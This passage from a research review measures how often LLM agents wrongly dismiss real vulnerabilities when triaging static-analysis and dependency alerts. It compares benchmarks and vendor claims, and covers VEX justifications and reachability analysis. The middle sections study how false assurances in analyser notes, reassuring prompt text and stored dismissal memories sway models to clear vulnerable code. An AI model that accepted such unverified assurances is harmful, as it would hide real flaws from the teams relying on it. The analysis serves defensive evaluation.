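| Llama 4 Maverick, simple prompt | 76.5% | about 73% | −0.020 |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest accuracy of any agent in the test, 67.9%, but missed more than three quarters of the vulnerabilities. Even the dismissals of the best agent, Gemini with the security prompt, were not much use. About 7% of the alerts it dismissed were real, compared with 11% if the same number had been dismissed at random.

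The paper also reports an F2 score, which should give missed vulnerabilities extra weight, but the published scores do not match the formula in the text. Under that formula, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the security prompt scores 0.394 and Gemini scores 0.391. A system that never dismissed anything would score 0.380.

The security prompt, written with expert help, cut Claude's miss rate from 41% to 28%. In one case, web code was meant to redirect visitors only to pages on the same site, but it let through addresses that began with two slashes, which browsers treat as links to another site. With the simple prompt, Claude assumed from the variable's name, `pathname`, that it could hold only a file path, and dismissed the alert. With the security prompt, Claude examined the filter itself and found the gap.

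Nobody checked the 2,438 presumed false alerts one by one. Feiglin and Dar removed findings that shared a CWE or a function with a known vulnerability, and argue that a simple pattern-matching scanner is usually wrong about the rest. If some of the remaining alerts are real, an agent is penalized for correctly keeping them. This distorts the removal rate and the correlation but not the miss rate, which depends only on the 299 CVEs.

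The miss rate could be lower than 28% for actual scanner alerts, because the scanner did not raise those 299 cases. They come from public records of fixed flaws, presented in the same format as the Semgrep findings. Many may be flaws that no SAST tool would report, and the agent gets no source-to-sink path to follow. The 28% therefore measures how often the model rejected a correct report of a known flaw.

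It is also unclear how well the benchmark measures triage. Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers to separate the CVEs from the Semgrep findings without examining the repository, and took the classifiers' limited success as a sign that the data offers few shortcuts. But the best classifier reached a correlation of 0.26 on a held-out part of the data, well above the best agent's 0.148 on the full set. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it is odd that a classifier using an embedding of the entry, a numerical summary of its text, predicts the label better than an agent that can read the whole repository.

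The models also tended to be right or wrong on the same cases. The researchers checked a handful that every model got wrong and found that the labels were correct. A second model may therefore catch fewer of the first model's mistakes than one would hope.

### Tencent's code review

Tencent's alerts have better labels because people had reviewed them as part of their normal work. The company's own analyser, BkCheck, scans each code change. A developer examines every alert and has to write down the reason for calling one false. A different reviewer then examines the alerts the developer called false, and more senior reviewers take those that remain in doubt. Because of these two rounds, a false alert can take 20 minutes.

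Du and colleagues collected 433 alerts reported between September 2024 and June 2025, 105 of them real. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1, ran each query three times and took the majority verdict. The ranges below cover the results of all four models.

| Method | Removal rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26–52% | 16–38% |
| Prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | 24–40% | 6–24% |
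| Prompt with worked examples | 43–72% | 17–41% |
| LLM4SA | 84–96% | 14–35% |
| LLM4PFA | 94–98% | 12–25% |

LLM4PFA, the system that checks whether the reported path is possible, did best overall. With Claude Opus 4 it removed 94% of the false alerts and missed 12% of the bugs. With GPT-4o it removed 98% and missed 25%. Between 4% and 7% of its dismissals were wrong, depending on the model.

Du and colleagues note that companies expect a miss rate of at most 10%, and LLM4PFA exceeded that with all four models. They nevertheless conclude that a model could replace one of the two rounds of human review. That is reasonable if the remaining reviewer still examines the alerts that the model marks as false. If nobody examined them, Tencent would miss between an eighth and a quarter of the bugs.

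The paper also estimates that the models' explanations cut the time a reviewer needs from about 10 minutes to about three, and says that even partly inaccurate explanations help. It does not report how many mistakes reviewers made at the faster pace, and without that number readers can't count the seven minutes as a saving.

The sample was probably easier than Tencent's full workload because Du and colleagues left out alerts that lacked context or that reviewers could not resolve. They acknowledge that BkCheck mostly raises alerts about short fragments of code, which suits the models. Functions in the cases that every method got wrong averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than those in the whole sample. The methods generally did best on division by zero and worst on null pointers, where a false alert often depends on complex conditions. All three bug types in the sample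 are general programming errors, so the results do not show how the same methods would handle SQL injection or weak cryptography.

### Newer models

Most of the models above date from 2024 or 2025. Li and colleagues tested some models from 2026 on their 200 Android driver alerts, and the results were no better. The model makes the final decision both in Codex, a general coding agent, and in BugLens, which leads a model through a fixed series of reasoning steps.

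| System and model | False alerts dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 | 45% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 27.5% |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 | 35% |
| BugLens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 | 14 | 35% |
| BugLens, GLM-5.1 | 132 | 17 | 42.5% |
| BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 4 | 10% |

The cautious instruction told Codex to put avoiding missed bugs first and to keep an alert when unsure. With it, Codex wrongly dismissed seven fewer bugs and left only one more false alert in the queue. It still wrongly dismissed 11 bugs.

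GPT-5.4 mini has the lowest miss rate in the table, but only because it dismissed so few alerts. Four of its 32 dismissals (12.5%) were wrong, almost the same share as for Codex without the cautious instruction.

Li and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5.5 better evidence by supplying the results of EVIDENT's program analyser, which the model could overrule. It dismissed four real bugs that the analyser had kept, and it dismissed four fewer false alerts than the analyser did. In three of the four wrong dismissals, it made an error about how the C language handles integers. In the fourth, it discounted an analyser warning because it classified the operation as safe.

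These figures come from people promoting a competing design, although some of them also built BugLens. They switched off the part of BugLens that assesses security impact so that both systems would perform the same task. Kernel driver code is also unusually hard to judge from a few files.

The newest model in any of these tests is the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, so the tests don't show how often later models dismiss real vulnerabilities. Later models may well do better, but stronger models don't necessarily dismiss fewer bugs. In BugLens, the three stronger models removed far more false alerts than GPT-5.4 mini but also dismissed at least three times as many bugs.

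### Vendor figures

Readers also need to convert the accuracy figures from vendors such as Semgrep and Datadog into miss and removal rates, but the published figures often do not include enough information to do so.

A vendor may report how often users agree with the model's dismissals. At best, this rate shows roughly what share of dismissals are wrong, and only if users check the code before agreeing. When few alerts are real vulnerabilities, the rate can also be high regardless of how well the model identifies them. In one set of 865 CodeQL alerts for Java, careful users would agree with 95.7% of the dismissals made by a product that dismissed everything.

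Feiglin and Dar cite a report by the security company Ghost Security in which 91% of 2,166 flagged vulnerabilities were noise. That rate is a reason to want automated triage, but it describes the scanner's output, not how well any model picks out the other 9%.

The most common claim is probably a reduction in false positives, but an academic example shows how much that can leave out. *Memoir* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the reasons for past false positives and applies them to new alerts. In a trial on production code at Tencent, the system reduced false positives from two scanners, CodeQL by 80% (from 30 to 6) and XCheck by 95% (from 149 to 8). Precision, here the share of remaining alerts that are real, rose from 42% to 68% for CodeQL and from 65% to 85% for XCheck.

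If those published figures are right, the system also dismissed around 40% of the real CodeQL alerts and more than 80% of the real XCheck alerts. For CodeQL, 30 false positives at 42% precision imply about 22 real alerts before filtering, and six at 68% imply about 13 afterwards. The same calculation for XCheck gives about 277 real alerts before and 45 after. Guan and colleagues warn that neither measure shows whether the real vulnerabilities were kept.

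The public test, on part of the 865 Java alerts, has the same problem. With GPT-4o, the system had an F1 of 98.8% for finding false positives, yet it dismissed three of the six real vulnerabilities. A version that updated its memory without checking the updates dismissed every alert, including the six real vulnerabilities, and still had an F1 of 97.7%.

The arithmetic holds, but the paper is a weak source for how well the system works. Parts of the discussion read as if they were written before the results came in, and some of the retention rates are impossible for a single run on six cases.

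### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about how trustworthy a dismissal is comes from differences in the share of alerts that were real in each test. The last column below recalculates the percentage of dismissals that were wrong as if 10% of the alerts in each test had been real.

| Test and system | Miss rate | Removal rate | Base rate | Wrong-dismissal share | Share at a 10% base rate |
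|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 94% | 52% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Vul4J, OpenHands with GPT-5 | 67% | 93% | 38% | 30% | 7.4% |
| SastBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro with security prompt | 42% | 65% | 11% | 7% | 6.7% |
| Tencent, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 94% | 24% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Android drivers, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45% | 78% | 20% | 13% | 6.1% |

In the published results, dismissals on the OWASP cases look almost three times as risky as those on SastBench, but at the same base rate they look less than half as risky. The adjustment to a common base rate assumes a system's miss and removal rates stay the same when the mix of alerts changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

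Miss rates differ so much partly because of how vulnerabilities were labeled, and not because of base rates. The people who built the OWASP Benchmark know which programs are vulnerable because they planted the flaws, but they also decided that an outdated hash function always counts as one. In Vul4J, the labels depend largely on one person, and changing three of the 19 "real" labels could move a miss rate by about 16 percentage points. At Tencent, if two reviewers both called a real bug a false positive and the model agreed, the dismissal would count as correct, making the model look safer than it is.

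The miss rate also depends on the mix of weaknesses. Without the four worst types, the OWASP miss rate would be 2.4%, while the same agent would miss over 70% on a benchmark made up mostly of cryptography alerts. Alerts can be hard even when there is a data path to follow. The Android bugs also involve data from an attacker reaching a dangerous operation, and GPT-5.5 missed over a quarter of them even with the cautious instruction. The path in the OWASP programs is short and usually stays within a file or two, but in a driver it can run through several layers of the kernel and depend on the size of an integer.

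The evidence is mixed on whether giving a model more context helps it avoid dismissing real vulnerabilities. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for AI agents, compares two versions of a model that checks suspected vulnerabilities. The version given only a few lines around the dangerous operation missed 9.5% of the real cases, while the version given the whole function missed 36.5%. The second version also removed more false alerts, but the published rates imply that about half of its additional dismissals were wrong. A simple filter with no language model missed only 0.3% of the real cases, though it left more false alerts behind. The researchers ultimately labelled every case by hand.

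On SastBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 31% of the vulnerabilities when it saw only the flagged lines and 43% when it had a simple prompt and could explore the repository. About one in ten of the additional alerts it dismissed in the second setup was a real vulnerability, roughly the rate expected from picking alerts at random.

In Xiong and Zhang's OSS-Fuzz experiment, by contrast, access to other files led the agent to dismiss 11 more false alerts and one more real one. In all three cases, the model dismissed more alerts when it could see more code, but the OSS-Fuzz test was the only one in which nearly all of the additional dismissals were right. More code gives a model more evidence, but also more material for arguing that the code is safe.

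## Why models accept false assurances that code is safe

Besides code, a model's prompt may contain comments, notes from a program analyser and the reasons people gave for earlier dismissals. Any of these can include an assurance, such as "this input is checked", that leads the model to judge the code safe. When the assurance is false, the code that disproves it is often only a few lines away. The model may still dismiss the alert, because it receives the assurance and the code as one stretch of text and nothing makes it compare the two.

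### True and false notes about the same operations

For *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested this on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public data set that matches each vulnerable function with its repaired version. They ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. In each audit, a model read one function and called it vulnerable or safe.

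Most audits included notes from a small program analyser that Liu and Gao had written. The notes listed risky operations, such as array accesses and divisions, with the conditions that hold at each one and anything the function fails to guarantee. The code stayed the same while the notes varied. A model was given no notes, all the true notes, only those about operations that the fix touched, or only those about other operations. Two further versions contained false notes. One gave a false assurance that a vulnerable function already had the missing check, and the other gave a false alarm that a repaired function lacked the check that the fix had added.

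One function in the media software GPAC uses a number called `pps_id` without ruling out negative values. A false assurance about this function would be "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)". Reading line 12 would show that this is false, because the line contains only `return -1;`.

The main results compare false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the difference comes from whether the notes were true, not from having notes. With true notes, the model deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions. With false notes it found 64%, missing ten functions that it had found with true notes and finding one that it had missed. Liu and Gao then ran seven models that they had not used before, and four of them found significantly fewer vulnerabilities with false notes, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points.

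False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any configuration, and they sometimes raised it. For example, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. The false alarms apparently made the model look for the check, which the repaired functions contained.

Liu and Gao measured how far a false assurance moved a model's verdicts towards "safe" and subtracted how far a false alarm moved them towards "vulnerable". A model swayed equally by both would score zero. The seven new models averaged +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved their verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Liu and Gao wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before running the seven models, but no outside party recorded the date.

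The effect of false assurances varies a lot between models and samples. Kimi K2.6 labeled almost everything vulnerable, and neither kind of false note changed that. False assurances lowered qwen-plus's score by only one point on the first set of functions but by 11 on a later set. A team therefore can't conclude from one small test that its model is immune.

### Models check alarms more often than assurances

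In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms 80% of the time and false assurances 28% of the time. The models typically responded to a false alarm by going to the line in question, quoting the check and concluding that the alarm was wrong, but when given a false assurance, they more often repeated it as fact and moved on to another operation. People do something similar with automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias.

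The model could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check it. In a separate task, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat only to compare each claim with the code, and it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from whether the model checks the claim against the code.

Models may also accept false assurances partly because these are harder to refute than false alarms. A model can refute a false alarm by finding one check in the code, but to refute a false assurance it has to establish that there is no such check. In tests on 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the model refuted every false alarm about 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance about only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

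### Why this matters when the output is a dismissal

Models check assurances that code is safe less than they check alarms. This makes false assurances a particular risk in triage, where a model looks for reasons an alert is harmless and can take an assurance as one. Wrongly believing an assurance removes the alert from the queue and can hide a vulnerability, whereas wrongly believing an alarm only leads to an unnecessary review.

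The models' scepticism about alarms can also be a problem when an alarm is correct. In the separate checking task, deepseek-chat refuted 45% of the true concerns, which were correct notes that a function failed to guarantee something. Many such concerns are not vulnerabilities, so 45% is not the rate at which the model misses vulnerabilities. The result still suggests that it sometimes rejects correct warnings even without a false assurance.

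The functions were short, and the models could not open other files. An agent with access to the whole project might check more. But Liu and Gao made every false assurance easy to disprove from the function itself, and a real mistake by an analyser may be much harder to spot.

Telling a model that code is safe can influence it, even without a claim about any particular line. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked code as safe. Compared with a neutral prompt, this lowered the share of vulnerabilities found in the C and C++ tests by 12 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for Qwen3 Coder, but barely affected GPT 5.2. A softer statement, that the code had passed its security checks before merging, lowered the share by only 2 points for Claude and 5 for Qwen.

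Across the tests, text that made models find fewer vulnerabilities also reduced their false alarms by almost the same amount. A "safe" label would therefore tend to raise both the removal rate and the miss rate during triage. Where most alerts are false, the team would mainly notice that the queue was shorter.

The instructions can have the same effect as an assurance. Shahriar and colleagues also told models that correctly identifying safe code avoids delays from false alarms, which lowered detection by an average of 25 points on the C and C++ code. Teams usually adopt a triage model to reduce false alarms, so a real triage prompt could easily include a sentence like this.

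Someone may also write text in a repository specifically to mislead a reviewer.

### Instructions, and checks in a separate call

Liu and Gao tried several ways to make models less likely to accept false assurances. The table shows how many vulnerable functions the models found when the notes contained such assurances. Every row except the last uses deepseek-chat.

| Remedy | Tested on | Change in vulnerable functions found |
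|---|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | First set | 64% to 82% |
| The same | 192 new pairs | 38% to 45%, not significant |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | First set | +11 points, not significant |
| Print the cited source line beside the note | First set | No effect |
| Remove all assurances | First set | No effect |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | Development set | +5 points |
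| Check claims in a separate call and withhold refuted ones | Development set | +6 points |
| Check claims in a separate call and show refuted ones | Development set | 59% to 72% |
| The same | 300 new pairs | 54% to 66% |
| The same, with qwen-plus | 300 new pairs | 78% to 84%, not significant |

The best instruction gained 18 points on the functions that Liu and Gao had used to choose it (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons). On new functions, the gain was only 7 points and not statistically significant. A team that tunes its triage prompt on a few dozen past alerts likewise risks overestimating how well the prompt will work on new ones.

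Printing the cited line beside the false note showed the model the contradiction, but the model did not use it. Removing the assurances did not help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

The remedy that kept working for deepseek-chat was to check the notes in a separate call. In the first call, the model receives the function and the claims, and must mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the line that decides it. In the second call, the model judges the function using the confirmed claims, the unclear claims marked as such, and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. On the 300 new pairs, this recovered 12 points with false assurances and left results with true notes unchanged. Qwen-plus gained half as much with false assurances, which could be chance, and may have done slightly worse with true notes.

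The separate check raised deepseek-chat's result on the new pairs by 12 points, although false assurances had lowered it by only about 6. Part of the gain may come from an unintended hint. Each false assurance described the very check that was missing from the code, so finding that the claim was false also showed where to look for the flaw. Real notes will not always identify the vulnerability so precisely. Even with the extra call, the model still missed a third of the vulnerable functions.

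The separate check also differs from asking a model to reconsider its own answer. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) covers alerts about possible attacks on running systems, which security staff triage in much the same way. In one method, the model reviewed its verdicts in the same conversation and changed 95 of them, of which 79 had been right and 16 wrong. It made 74 of these changes without retrieving any new record. A second method turned 132 correct verdicts into wrong ones and corrected 25. Reconsidering a verdict without new evidence thus did more harm than good, whereas Liu and Gao's first call has the model test specific claims against the code.

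### Reasons saved from earlier dismissals

Many triage systems save the reasons for past dismissals and show them to the model later. This helps the model account for protections specific to the project, but it also fills the prompt with assurances that code is safe.

GitHub's security researchers use a pipeline that reuses recorded reasons for dismissing alerts in the same repository. In one case, the recorded reason was a custom permission check, and the model used it to reject an alert it had previously kept. This step collects only reasons for dismissing alerts, not reasons why similar alerts were real. The researchers review everything before they report a vulnerability to a project, which protects the project from false reports but may not catch a real alert that the model rejected.

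Commercial products can apply a developer's reason for dismissing one finding to later scans. Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* (2026) describes short written instructions, called memories, that tell the scanner's model which findings to ignore. When a developer dismisses a finding and explains why, the software can turn the explanation into a suggested memory, which applies to all future scans if an administrator approves it. About 26% of the memories Semgrep analysed concerned code that never runs in production, and 22% concerned protections built into a framework.

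In one of Semgrep's example memories, all of an application's routes pass through a class that checks the user's login token, so findings about missing authentication are false positives. This may be true when someone writes the memory, but if a developer later adds a route that bypasses the class, the memory becomes a false assurance about that route. Semgrep's *best practices for memories* advises against memories that apply only to the original finding. General memories save more work, but a wrong one affects more alerts.

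Datadog takes a more cautious approach, according to Maring's *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories*. Past reports and notes each apply to a single scanner rule, but across all of an organisation's repositories. They serve as "evidence, not a suppression list", and the model must decide whether they fit each finding. The design is sensible, but Maring doesn't report how often the model decides correctly, and Liu and Gao's results are a reason to want those figures.

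### How one wrong reason spreads

Suppose a developer dismisses an SQL injection alert with the comment "`clean()` makes the input safe". But `clean()` only removes HTML tags, which does not protect a database query. The triage system stores a general version of the comment. A week later, the scanner reports another SQL injection in a different file, where the input also passes through `clean()`. The system retrieves the stored reason, and the model dismisses the alert. If the system saves that verdict as a further example, the next model has two precedents based on the developer's one mistake, and every later dismissal looks consistent with the record.

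Guan and colleagues' system, Memoir, has two safeguards against bad memories. To create memories, it has a language model write down why each past alert was false, including the condition that makes the code safe and the step that stops harmful data from reaching the sink. It then groups similar cases and writes one general entry for each group, with rules for checking whether the entry applies. For a new alert, Memoir retrieves the five closest entries and lets an entry influence the verdict only if it concerns the same kind of false positive and the new code meets the recorded condition.

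This check should catch a correct reason applied to the wrong code. If an entry depends on a list of permitted file names and the new code has no such list, the entry fails the check. The check gives much less protection against a reason that was wrong from the start. In the `clean()` example, the new alert matches the entry because it has the same type of flaw and the same call. To catch the error, the check would have to read `clean()` and test whether the stored claim about it is true. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the memories depend on correct past labels.

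They also report that removing the check lowered the share of correct dismissals from 97.7% to 92.4%. The second figure cannot be right for this test, because it implies about ten wrong dismissals and the test contained only six real alerts.

The second safeguard applies when the system updates its memory. Guan and colleagues compared a fixed memory, one that accepted every update, and one that accepted only updates that passed a test. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

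| Memory | False alerts dismissed (of 127) | Real alerts dismissed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 3 |
| Updated without checks | 127 | 6 |
| Updated with checks | 111 | 3 |

With checks on its updates, the system dismissed 11 more false alerts than it did with a fixed memory, but no more real ones. Six real alerts are far too few to show that checked updates are safe. When the stakes are high, Guan and colleagues recommend using the system to aid expert review, not to replace it.

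Studies of other kinds of agents suggest that errors in memory are hard to remove. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), errors in a driving agent's initial memory made its performance drop rapidly within 500 runs, even though the agent added nothing to that memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can survive the deletion of the rule that introduced it. The agent leaves a record of what it did under the wrong rule, and later derives a new rule with the same error from that record. They found associations that fit this explanation but did not prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

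Wang and colleagues also compared agents that saved the rules they derived with agents that kept only records of past tasks and wrote fresh guidance each time. Keeping only the records worked better in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The tests used simulated household tasks and online shopping, and nobody has shown that the same holds for security triage. But a triage system could easily use the same design, storing the old alert, its code and the final decision, and having the model work out afresh whether the reason for that decision applies to a new alert.

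A team that finds a wrong reason should therefore delete it and also review every dismissal that relied on it. Those dismissals may be wrong, and a model can learn the same reason again from any that stay in the history. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a study of chatbots with long-term memory, correcting the memory alone removed 70% of the remaining error. Correcting only the later questions that repeated the error removed 28%, and doing both removed 98%.

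### Why repeated runs share the error

Klieber and colleagues' consistency check catches only mistakes that vary from run to run, and a false assurance is the same in every run. If an assurance made a model wrongly dismiss an alert in nine runs out of ten, three runs would unanimously dismiss it 73% of the time.

The measurements in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* fit this explanation. Switching from reassuring to alarming text changed the share of vulnerabilities found by about 20 percentage points. When Shahriar and colleagues ran their tests three times on part of the data, the variation between runs averaged only about 3 points. Lowering the models' randomness setting to zero made almost no difference.

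A second model from another company may not help much if it reads the same notes. False assurances significantly lowered detection in at least one model from each of the four vendors Liu and Gao tested. A team could get a more independent second opinion by leaving the notes and stored reasons out of one run and having a person review any alert on which the runs disagree. In the closest approach Liu and Gao tried, the model judged the code first and then reconsidered with the notes. That recovered only 5 points, perhaps because the same model still saw the false assurance before its final verdict.

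## Dismissing alerts about vulnerable dependencies

A false positive from a SAST tool describes a flaw that does not exist, whereas a dependency alert usually describes a real flaw in the package. The question is whether an attacker could exploit that flaw through the application that uses the package, and the answer can differ between applications. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models make this judgement, includes a heap overflow in the image library libwebp. Attackers could exploit it through Chrome, Firefox and Electron, but not through Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

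DefectDojo, a program for managing security findings, records a finding as a false positive when the vulnerable code is present but unreachable. That verdict depends on how the application uses the package, so a change to the application can make it wrong even if the scanner and the package stay the same.

### Five questions and five justifications

Suppliers can publish their answer in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. *VEX Status Justification* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five justifications for "not affected". The manual of DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, matches each one to a question. The table follows that order and adds the evidence each answer needs.

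| Question | Justification for dismissal | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product contain the component? | Component_not_present | Every manifest and lock file, any copied source code, and the packages in the finished build |
| Does the shipped version contain the vulnerable code? | Vulnerable_code_not_present | The exact version, the build settings, and any fixes that a distributor has added |
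| Does the application call that code? | Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path | The name of the vulnerable function, and a search of every route to it, including routes through other packages |
| Can an attacker control its input? | Vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary | The path from each outside input, and the conditions that trigger the flaw |
| Does the product block the attack? | Inline_mitigations_already_exist | The location of the protection, and proof that it covers every known attack |

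DevGuard advises users to work down the list of justifications because the earlier ones are stronger claims and easier to verify. Alrich (2023) similarly argues that the last three, unlike the first two, require someone to prove a negative. Checking everything a program might do is much harder than checking a complete list of packages.

The last justification is also narrower than it sounds. According to e3-core, a Python library that supports VEX, the protection must be part of the product, must completely prevent exploitation by known routes, and must not be configurable or removable by users. A company's web application firewall would therefore not count.

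VEX statements don't remove the need for triage. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) calls issuing one a business decision for most suppliers, so many alerts will have no VEX statement. The justification field is optional, and CISA describes its contents as assertions. A supplier's VEX statement may therefore give the model another unverified assurance that the code is safe.

### How a model can get each answer wrong

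*LLM agents for vulnerability identification and verification of CVEs*, by ZeMicheal, Chen and colleagues, reports that in a 2024 test of NVIDIA's first agent for this task, the model struggled to compare version numbers, such as whether 1.9.1 comes before 1.10. The researchers gave it a separate tool for these comparisons. Linux distributions complicate the comparison because they often repair an old version of a package without adopting the new version number.

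An agent can also examine the wrong version of the code. Barsch and colleagues checked 32 assessments of applications that were exploitable. In nine of them, the agent had read a newer, patched version of the library and concluded that the application was safe. One agent looked at OpenSSL 4.0 when the case specified 1.1.1m. The set-up did not force the agents to use the right version, so a stricter one would probably prevent many of these mistakes.

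Indirect dependencies make the first question harder. The vulnerable package may not appear in the project's manifest, because another package brings it in. Some projects also copy a library's source code into their own repository without listing it in any manifest.

Checking whether an application calls the vulnerable code requires identifying the vulnerable function, and advisories are often vague about which one it is. Barsch and colleagues note that public vulnerability records often leave out the inputs and conditions that trigger a flaw. A model that picks the wrong function can search the whole repository, find no call to it, and write a convincing explanation for dismissing the alert. Barsch and colleagues found that the agent treated missing evidence as evidence in 37 of the 96 assessments they reviewed.

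The last two questions often depend on settings that are not in the repository. An administrator may enable an optional feature when starting a server, or expose an internal service to the internet. *VEX-Bench* labels each case according to the project's documented or default conditions, so even a perfect score would not show that a model has correct information about a company's own setup.

### From advisory to verdict: Brotli in MongoDB

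One of the cases Barsch and colleagues used concerns MongoDB, a database server, and Brotli, a compression library. It takes four steps to reach a verdict:

1. The advisory describes a buffer overflow in Brotli versions before 1.0.8. It affects "one-shot" decompression, in which a program decompresses all of its input in a single call.
2. MongoDB 8.2.6 includes an older version of Brotli. The component and the vulnerable code are both present, which rules out the first two justifications.
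3. An attacker would have to get compressed data to Brotli, for example in a network message. The setting `net.compression.compressors` determines which compression methods the server accepts for those messages. Its default value is "snappy, zstd, zlib", so a server with the default settings does not use Brotli for them.
4. The verdict is "not affected", and the closest justification is Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path. Inline_mitigations_already_exist would be wrong, because an administrator can change the setting.

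The verdict holds only for the default configuration. MongoDB accepts this setting from the command line or a configuration file, neither of which has to be in the repository. A model given only the source code can therefore establish that MongoDB is safe by default, but someone still has to check how the company's servers are configured.

A single entry in that list can reverse the result. The default list does include zlib, and the same test set contains an exploitable MongoDB flaw that leaks memory through zlib compression. A model that relied only on the claim that "MongoDB's compression settings make this safe" would wrongly dismiss that flaw.

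### Reachability analysis and its missing links

Reachability analysis is an automated attempt to answer the third question. A tool builds a call graph, in which each function is a node and each call is a link, and then searches for a path from the program's entry points to the vulnerable function. If it finds no path, it reports the function as unreachable. A language model may use such a tool or search for a path itself by opening files.

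A single missing link in the call graph can make a whole part of a program look unreachable. To test this, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, used Joern to build call graphs for two small Python programs, then ran the programs and recorded which functions ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph marked 123 functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for subdomains, 19 of the 24 functions marked as unreachable ran.

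Most of the missing links came from ordinary Python code. When a user types a command such as "record", asciinema stores the matching class in a variable and calls it through that variable. The call graph had no link from that call to the class. Adding four missing links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

These error rates are not typical of Python programs, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose the two programs for the differences between Joern's graph and one built by hand. They also studied functions in the programs' own code, not in libraries, though any path to a vulnerable library function has to pass through that code first.

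A rule meant to catch these errors changed suspicious "not reachable" verdicts to "unknown". It caught 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema, but none of the five that concerned Semgrep security findings. The rule checked for signs of trouble near the function itself, but the missing link was often several calls away.

Other languages have similar problems. Java programs can use reflection to choose a class or method by name while running. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a study of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which unit tests ran the vulnerable code behind 11 alerts even though static analysis had classified the dependencies as unused. They also cite a tool for npm, the JavaScript package system, that missed 47.6% of the reachable cases that people had found by hand.

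Running a program can prove that code is reachable, but not that it is unreachable. *FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write short programs that try to reach a given library call in a Java project, then runs them to check whether they do. The projects' existing tests covered an average of 54% of the library calls. The generated programs reached 609 of the 1,465 calls that the tests did not cover, leaving 856 undecided. The method also leaves out calls from one library to another, which is how projects reach many of their indirect dependencies.

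Rule-based reachability tools removed few false alerts in *VEX-Bench*. Of 30 Go cases, seven were real vulnerabilities and 23 were false alerts. Without reachability analysis, OSV-Scanner reported all seven vulnerabilities and 22 of the false alerts. With reachability analysis, it dismissed seven more false alerts but also one real vulnerability. Govulncheck has to build the project first, which worked in only 19 cases, and it reported two of the seven vulnerabilities.

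### Miss rates in two tests from 2026

There is much less evidence on how language models handle dependency alerts than on how they handle SAST alerts. The two main tests on dependency alerts together contain 40 real vulnerabilities, compared with more than 1,400 in the OWASP test alone.

*VEX-Bench* has 75 cases, 22 of them real, from popular Go, Java and Python projects. Each agent received a project and a vulnerability number and had to find the advisory on its own. The table gives averages over three runs, and the removal rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

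| Model | Miss rate | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 91% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 91% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33% | 88% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 86% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 89.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 88.4%. But GPT-5.5 missed more than twice as many real vulnerabilities, and about 11% of its dismissals were wrong, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

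Claude's lead is uncertain because there were only 22 real cases. It missed about three of them per run, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 3% to 35%. The scoring also counts a run that timed out or gave an invalid answer as a failure. MiniMax-M2.7 timed out in 12% of its runs, so its rate of actual wrong dismissals may be lower than the rate in the table.

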